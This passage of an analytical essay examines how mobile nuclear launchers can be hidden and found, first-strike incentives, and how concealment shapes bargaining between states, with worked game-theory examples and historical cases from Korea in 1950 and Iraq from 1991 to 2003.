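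The searcher could respond to the mesh by using satellites to detect exhaust gas leaking from it. The hider would then have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or run its launchers on electric power. Pimpale thinks this sequence favours the attacker, because it turns a cheap force that could go anywhere into an expensive one tied to known places. The arithmetic supports this for short tunnels. Mesh does not stop a blast, so if a warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, about 60 warheads could cover a straight tunnel 480 kilometres long, however many launchers were inside. Covering 2,000 kilometres would take 250 warheads. A nuclear force therefore needs space as well as cover, and small countries have less space.

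Radio decoys are cheaper than tunnels, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could run hundreds of fake transmitters for every real one. These decoys would undermine the listening methods that Long and Green's case for tracking missiles largely depends on.

Fetter and Sankaran's strongest argument is that an attacker could not be confident in its recognition software, because a hider may never show its full set of tricks in peacetime for the software to be tested against. An attacker can learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, as both sides have in Ukraine, but in a disarming strike the first serious test would be the attack itself. Horowitz adds that the launchers could also move before the missiles arrived. A leader would have to trust every part of this system to work at once, against an enemy trying to make it fail.

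### Launchers in garrison

None of this protects launchers parked at their bases. According to Pimpale, Russia and China normally keep their mobile nuclear launchers in garrison and send them out only in a crisis. The attacker knows where the garrisons are, so a surprise attack in peacetime would destroy those launchers without having to track them. The attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea, and hit the silos before their missiles were launched.

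A state can reduce this danger by keeping some launchers on patrol all the time. If it keeps ten of its 100 launchers in the field and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. With 30 in the field, the chance is 79 per cent. But patrols wear out vehicles and crews, and put nuclear weapons on public roads.

More accurate missiles make the garrisons and silos more tempting targets. Pimpale estimates that a missile that usually lands within 10 to 15 metres of its target could destroy a silo with a 0.3-kiloton warhead, and that a strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A leader might find such a strike easier to consider. But a warhead that small is useless against a launcher if the attacker knows its position only to within a kilometre, so dispersing the launchers would force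 the attacker back to larger weapons.

Surprise would also be hard to achieve. Pimpale expects months of preparation involving submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, during which a single leak could lead the rival to move its launchers into the field.

### China after the attacks of 2025

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in cargo trucks, and Israel attacked Iran's missile launchers. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's working strategic bombers. It also cites an Israeli claim to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, though other Israeli estimates are higher. Both attacks would have failed as disarming strikes, but they showed that a patient attacker could do great damage to such forces with spies, drones and conventional weapons.

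China appears to see its own forces as similarly exposed. CSIS says that Chinese strategists increasingly worry about non-nuclear attacks on their nuclear weapons, and that both their writings and China's building programme reflect a wish for a force that can survive a first strike. However, CSIS cites no Chinese statement about either attack, so the link to 2025 is an American inference. CSIS says only that the attacks may deepen Beijing's suspicion of new American and allied weapons.

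CSIS used a model that the Chinese researcher Wu Riqiang published in 2020 to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American nuclear strike. China is building about 350 new silos, but satellites can easily see them. In the model, no silo missiles would survive a strike today, and only two or three would survive one in 2035. China keeps one missile submarine on patrol at a time, and its submarines are much noisier than American or Russian ones. Mobile missiles on high alert are the most likely to survive, but in the 2030s at most 22 launchers would remain, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

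Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would still be a catastrophe. If the 44 American interceptors were spread evenly among them and each had a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target, about ten warheads would get through. CSIS also argues that the United States could not safely attempt the attack, because it would need to hold back perhaps half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and its conventional missiles might be used up or lack the range. The results depend heavily on Wu's estimates of how often American sensors would find a launcher, which nobody outside the two governments can check.

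### When a state doubts its own concealment

A state may respond to better surveillance by building more weapons. If a rival can find each launcher with a probability of 95 per cent, a force of 100 leaves five survivors on average. If the rival improves to 99 per cent, the state needs 500 launchers to keep the same five. Its neighbours cannot be sure that the extra 400 are meant only to offset the expected losses. A 2019 American forecast said China would double its nuclear forces within ten years, and Bracken suggests that Beijing's fear of AI-directed search may explain the expansion. CSIS notes other possible motives, including prestige.

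A state can also decide to launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands. This makes hiding less important, since a missile that has left its silo cannot be destroyed there. But it leaves very little time to discover that the warning is false. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and give an order. A government that accepted these estimates might let junior commanders launch on their own authority. If the chance of a convincing false alarm were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26 per cent.

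Sending the launchers out of garrison makes them safer from a surprise attack, but in a crisis it may provoke one. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and fears that Pakistan and North Korea do not understand how dangerous doing so would be. A rival watching by satellite would see the preparations and know it had only hours before the targets disappeared. Fetter and Sankaran make the same point about bombers and submarines leaving their bases. Better surveillance can therefore create pressure to attack even if it cannot follow launchers once they reach the forest.

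These pressures can arise even when neither side can actually disarm the other. Bracken recalls that in the 1980s, more accurate missiles, submarine hunting and plans for missile defence gave the United States a first-strike threat that was only theoretical but still led to paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a malfunction rather than an attack.

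Horowitz expects that states confident in their second-strike forces will be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating their warning systems to save time. There is still too little evidence to test this, and armed forces have good reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But AI warning software would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and an officer with a few minutes to check its report might trust it more than Petrov trusted the report he received.

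## What concealment gains and costs a weaker state in bargaining

States settle most disputes without fighting, but what each side demands and concedes depends on how it expects a war to go. A weaker state that hides its strength therefore changes the terms a rival offers as well as its own chances in battle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, some division of the prize would leave both sides better off than fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on one. One of Fearon's answers is that each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and may get a better deal by lying about them.

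### A worked example

Suppose a weaker state and a stronger rival dispute a border region worth 1, and a war would leave each of them 0.1 worse off. The weaker state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it is well armed and a 20 per cent chance if it is poorly armed. War is worth 0.4 to a well-armed state (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.1 to a poorly armed one (0.2 − 0.1). The rival makes one final offer, and the state accepts anything at least as good as war. A rival that knew how well armed the state was would offer 0.4 to a well-armed state and 0.1 to a poorly armed one. The state would accept either offer, so there would be no war.

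Now suppose the state hides its forces, so that the rival has only a belief *q*, the probability that the state is well armed. If the rival offers 0.4, any state accepts and the rival keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.1, a poorly armed state accepts and the rival keeps 0.9, but a well-armed state fights, and war is worth only 0.4 to the rival. On average the low offer brings the rival

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.9 − 0.5q

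This is less than 0.6 when *q* is above 0.6, so the rival then makes the generous offer. When *q* is below 0.6, the rival makes the low offer and accepts the risk of war.

| What the rival believes | Its offer | Poorly armed state gets | Well-armed state gets | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the truth | 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0% |
| q = 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |
| q = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4, by fighting | 50% |
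| q = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4, by fighting | 20% |

Concealment helps a poorly armed state if the rival is worried enough, and otherwise it risks a war. It never helps a well-armed state, which gets 0.4 whatever happens. If the two sides bargained and split the difference, concealment could hurt the well-armed state. Both sides would prefer any settlement giving it between 0.4 and 0.6 to war, so it might get 0.5 if it showed its strength, but would still get 0.4 if it hid its strength and had to fight.

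### What better sensors do to the offer

At a *q* of 0.6, learning the truth would be worth 0.12 to the rival, more than a war would cost it, so the rival has good reason to spend heavily on surveillance. Surveillance would also prevent the war if it were perfect, but otherwise it can cause one.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so that without sensors the rival would offer 0.4 and keep the peace. The rival then buys a system that reports a strong force for 80 per cent of well-armed states and, because of decoys, for 10 per cent of poorly armed ones. If the system reports nothing, the chance that the state is well armed falls from 70 to 34 per cent. The rival then offers only 0.1, and a well-armed state that has successfully hidden its launchers goes to war. The overall chance of war rises from zero to 14 per cent, yet the rival's average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.65.

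Sensors are also much better at counting launchers than at measuring a government's willingness to use them. Fearon points out that war can break out even when both sides agree on their relative strength. Suppose everyone knows that the state has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but only its own leaders know whether a war would cost them 0.1 or 0.3. Satellite images cannot show the rival which it is. The rival can offer 0.4 and secure peace, or offer 0.2 and hope that the cost is high. The low offer is the better gamble whenever the rival thinks the chance of facing the more determined government is below one half.

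### Why the state cannot simply say how strong it is

If the rival raised its offer to any state that claimed to be well armed, every state would make the claim, so the rival learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told the ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

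To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Fearon notes that such signals often work because they raise the risk of war, so sending one may cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Japan faced this problem before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost certain" meant 90 per cent, and war cost each side 0.1 as in the example, Russia would have wanted at least 0.8 of the prize and Japan at least 0.4, which together exceed the whole prize. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions.

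Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about how good the Japanese army had become. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

### The dilemma of revealing

Like Japan, any state with a secret advantage faces a dilemma. The advantage cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, but revealing it may let the rival find a countermeasure. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. American leaders kept quiet about their success in tracking Soviet submarines because the Soviets could have found a countermeasure.

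In the border dispute, suppose again that the two sides split the difference. A state whose strength is known gets a share equal to its chance of winning. A state that hides its strength and fights after receiving a low offer gets 0.4. The state should therefore reveal its capability if it would still have more than a 40 per cent chance of winning after the rival's countermeasures. If those countermeasures would cut its chance from 50 to 30 per cent, it does better to keep the secret and fight.

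*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that earlier scholars overstated the case for secrecy, because in a long peacetime rivalry the political gains from showing a capability can outweigh the military loss. It expects a state to reveal a capability if the state could duplicate it by other means and the adversary seems unlikely to respond well. Green and Long's 2017 article gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Americans kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983 the Americans disclosed intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. They had other ways of listening,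 and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while lying about how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect on radar, but fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Part of this account comes from a man who helped to design the deception, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even without it. Holmes (2020), reviewing *Conceal or Reveal?* in *Article Review 145*, similarly suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships at a given range without disclosing how the missile does it. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform worse than expected in battle, because its crews have never practised with it in realistic conditions.

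These examples all come from the United States, which could tolerate losing an occasional secret. A weaker state usually has fewer alternatives, so by Green and Long's reasoning it should conceal more. Any trick it reveals will also stop working sooner if its rival can retrain its recognition software within days. Mobile launchers are easier to advertise, because the state can parade them through the capital and then hide where they go, much as nuclear powers publicise their missile submarines but not their patrol routes.

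### Feigning weakness

In the worked example, secrecy changes the rival's offer but not the odds in battle. If secrecy also allows a surprise attack, a well-armed state may gain from concealment after all. Suppose surprise raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. War is then worth 0.5 to the state, but a rival that knew its strength and prepared would offer only 0.4. The state would therefore rather be underestimated and fight than reveal its strength and accept the offer.

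In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) models a state that may be strong or weak and makes a demand of an opponent. The opponent can accept the demand or fight, and if it fights it can pay for extra forces, which are worth the money only against a strong state. A large demand signals strength, but if the opponent rejects it, the state must fight a prepared enemy. A strong state therefore sometimes makes the modest demand of a weak one. It gets less if the opponent accepts, but catches the opponent unprepared if the opponent fights.

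Slantchev applies the model to China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American-led UN forces from taking over North Korea. It sent warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but made few visible preparations for war. Meanwhile it moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea over mountain roads. Men, animals and equipment stayed under camouflage during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November the American command estimated that it faced at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 UN troops. It launched an offensive on 24 November, which a Chinese counter-attack shattered.

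The concealment succeeded as denial, but it also hid the best evidence that China's threats were serious. Entering early and openly might have persuaded the UN forces to stop further south, but it might also have exposed the Chinese columns to American bombers. Slantchev thinks war may already have been unavoidable by November, in which case China lost little by the secrecy.

Surprisingly, a strong state in the model feigns weakness less often the more it gains from an unprepared opponent, because larger gains lead the opponent to prepare as a precaution even if it thinks the state is probably weak. A rival that has studied the Korean War might keep forces in reserve even if its satellites found little or nothing.

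Slantchev also describes how deception can make an opponent's threats less informative to the deceiver. A state that has made its opponent overconfident will tend to dismiss the opponent's threats as a product of that overconfidence, even if the opponent really is strong.

### Keeping a rival guessing

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is uncertain. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) examine the source of that uncertainty. In their models, two states begin with no secrets, choose how much to spend on their forces, and then bargain. They find that both states have reason to keep each other guessing about their resulting military strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

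A simplified version of the border dispute shows why. Suppose arming well costs the weaker state 0.15, and the rival cannot see whether it has done so. If the rival were sure that the state had armed, it would offer 0.4, and the state would do better not to arm. If the rival were sure that the state had not armed, it would offer 0.1, and the state would do better to arm and fight, which would bring it 0.25 after the cost of arming. Neither belief can last, because each gives the state a reason to do the opposite of what the rival expects. In the only stable outcome, the state arms 60 per cent of the time and the rival offers 0.4 half the time. War breaks out when an armed state receives the low offer, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

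The state gets 0.25 on average and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival could see the weapons, the state would arm openly and accept 0.4, and both sides would get the same average shares without a war. Secrecy therefore benefits neither side in this example. But the state can't solve the problem just by promising to be open. It would have to let the rival inspect its weapons, and inspectors who count the launchers also learn where to bomb them.

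Concealment is more dangerous if the hidden programme could permanently change the balance of power. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that peace prevails when a state's rivals can see its military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making large ones. If the state can hide them, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme.

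Some of those strikes will hit states that have built nothing. Every state would be tempted to arm in secret if a rival never attacked on suspicion, but if the rival always did, few states would arm and most of the attacks would be pointless. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War* offers this logic as one explanation for the American invasion of 2003, assuming that Washington lacked good enough intelligence about the Iraqi programme.

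### Iraq's weapons, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN made the lifting of sanctions on Iraq depend on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The United States invaded in 2003 believing that Iraq had not done so. Duelfer (2010), a former senior UN inspector, writes that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of such weapons when American forces took Baghdad.

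After the invasion, Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, the American team that investigated what had happened to the weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the section on Saddam Hussein's aims in the group's 2004 report, concludes that Iraq's capability was essentially gone by the end of 1991. After that, Saddam's main goal was to end the sanctions while keeping the expertise to start again.

Saddam Hussein had reasons not to look disarmed. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, and had later deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad and helped him crush a Shi'a revolt at home. His senior officials all saw Iran as Iraq's main enemy in the region. According to RFE/RL, the inspectors found that he had been deliberately ambiguous about whether he had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether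 the weapons existed.

In the terms of the worked example, Saddam wanted *q* to be high in Tehran and low in Washington, but both capitals were watching the same inspections. In the example, a rival that fears the state's weapons makes a better offer, but a high *q* had a different effect in Washington. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have quickly shifted power in Iraq's favour. A rival may be deterred if it thinks a weapon already works, but it has a reason to attack now if it thinks the weapon is a few years away.

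Iraq's past concealment made it harder for inspectors to believe the truth. Iraq had obstructed them from the start, turning over only its most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, it handed over a large store of weapons documents at a chicken farm, which gave the inspectors reason to wonder what else it was hiding.

A state with a long record of successful concealment gets much less credit for a clean inspection, even if it has no banned weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is an even chance that a state has such weapons, and inspectors then find nothing. If inspectors would have found real weapons 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the weapons exist falls to 9 per cent. If the state is so good at hiding things that they would have found weapons only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 41 per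 cent.

Confessing would not necessarily have helped Iraq. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how further revelations made sanctions relief unlikely, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. By 2002, each admission of an old deception also strengthened the case for war. Iraq's leaders also struggled to make their subordinates cooperate with the inspectors, so some of what looked like a policy of obstruction may have been disobedience or fear.

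The evidence for deliberate ambiguity comes largely from interviews with captured officials. The investigators questioned them at length, gave some of them written "homework" and checked their answers against documents. But many detainees feared prosecution, and some blamed people who were dead or had fled. Saddam's fear for his own safety could also explain why he obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. They were searching the security organisations that kept him alive, and in 1999 American officials told reporters that the United States had used the inspection team to plant listening devices. A ruler who feared assassination would have kept inspectors out even if he had nothing else to hide. Saddam could have had both motives, and an analyst in Washington would have seen the same behaviour either way.

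Iran did not invade Iraq while Saddam Hussein kept it unclear whether he had weapons of mass destruction, but it may have had other reasons for holding back, so nobody can say whether the ambiguity deterred it. The harm to Saddam is much clearer, because suspicion about the weapons was the main American argument for the war that removed him from power.

### What the models leave out

The simple models treat a state as a single actor that knows its own strength. According to the Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, frightened Iraqi scientists kept reporting that the next wonder weapon was nearly ready, and even Saddam was somewhat unsure of the truth. The models also usually include only one rival, whereas Saddam was trying to shape the views of several. The political scientist David Lake argues that the war should lead scholars to study how leaders actually think. Debs and Monteiro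 reply that a rational model with hidden weapons programmes can explain the war. Their model accounts well for an attack made on poor evidence, but it does not explain why officials in Washington were so confident in their reading of that evidence.

Another assumption is that the listener ignores cheap talk because it knows why the speaker might lie. Software that forecasts an opponent's behaviour from news and official statements, of the kind that parts of China's armed forces have tried to buy, might give such talk some weight. A weaker state could then gain something from a bluff that an experienced diplomat would ignore, or alarm its rival with a statement meant only for voters at home.

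The worked example also ignores the possibility that the rival knows its evidence may be fake. Suppose *q* is 0.5, and the state parades 40 launchers to get a better offer. If the rival thinks a poorly armed state would have a 30 per cent chance of staging an equally convincing parade, *q* rises to 0.77 and the rival offers 0.4. If the state is well known for using decoys and the rival puts that chance at 80 per cent, *q* rises only to 0.56. The rival still offers 0.1, so a state with 40 real launchers has to fight for terms it could have got peacefully.

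To show that its launchers are real, the state could let a foreign officer choose one and climb onto it, although this would reveal details that help the rival's software recognise the others. A test launch is also convincing, because a decoy cannot fly and the rival's own satellites will record the exhaust, but it proves only that the state had one working missile.
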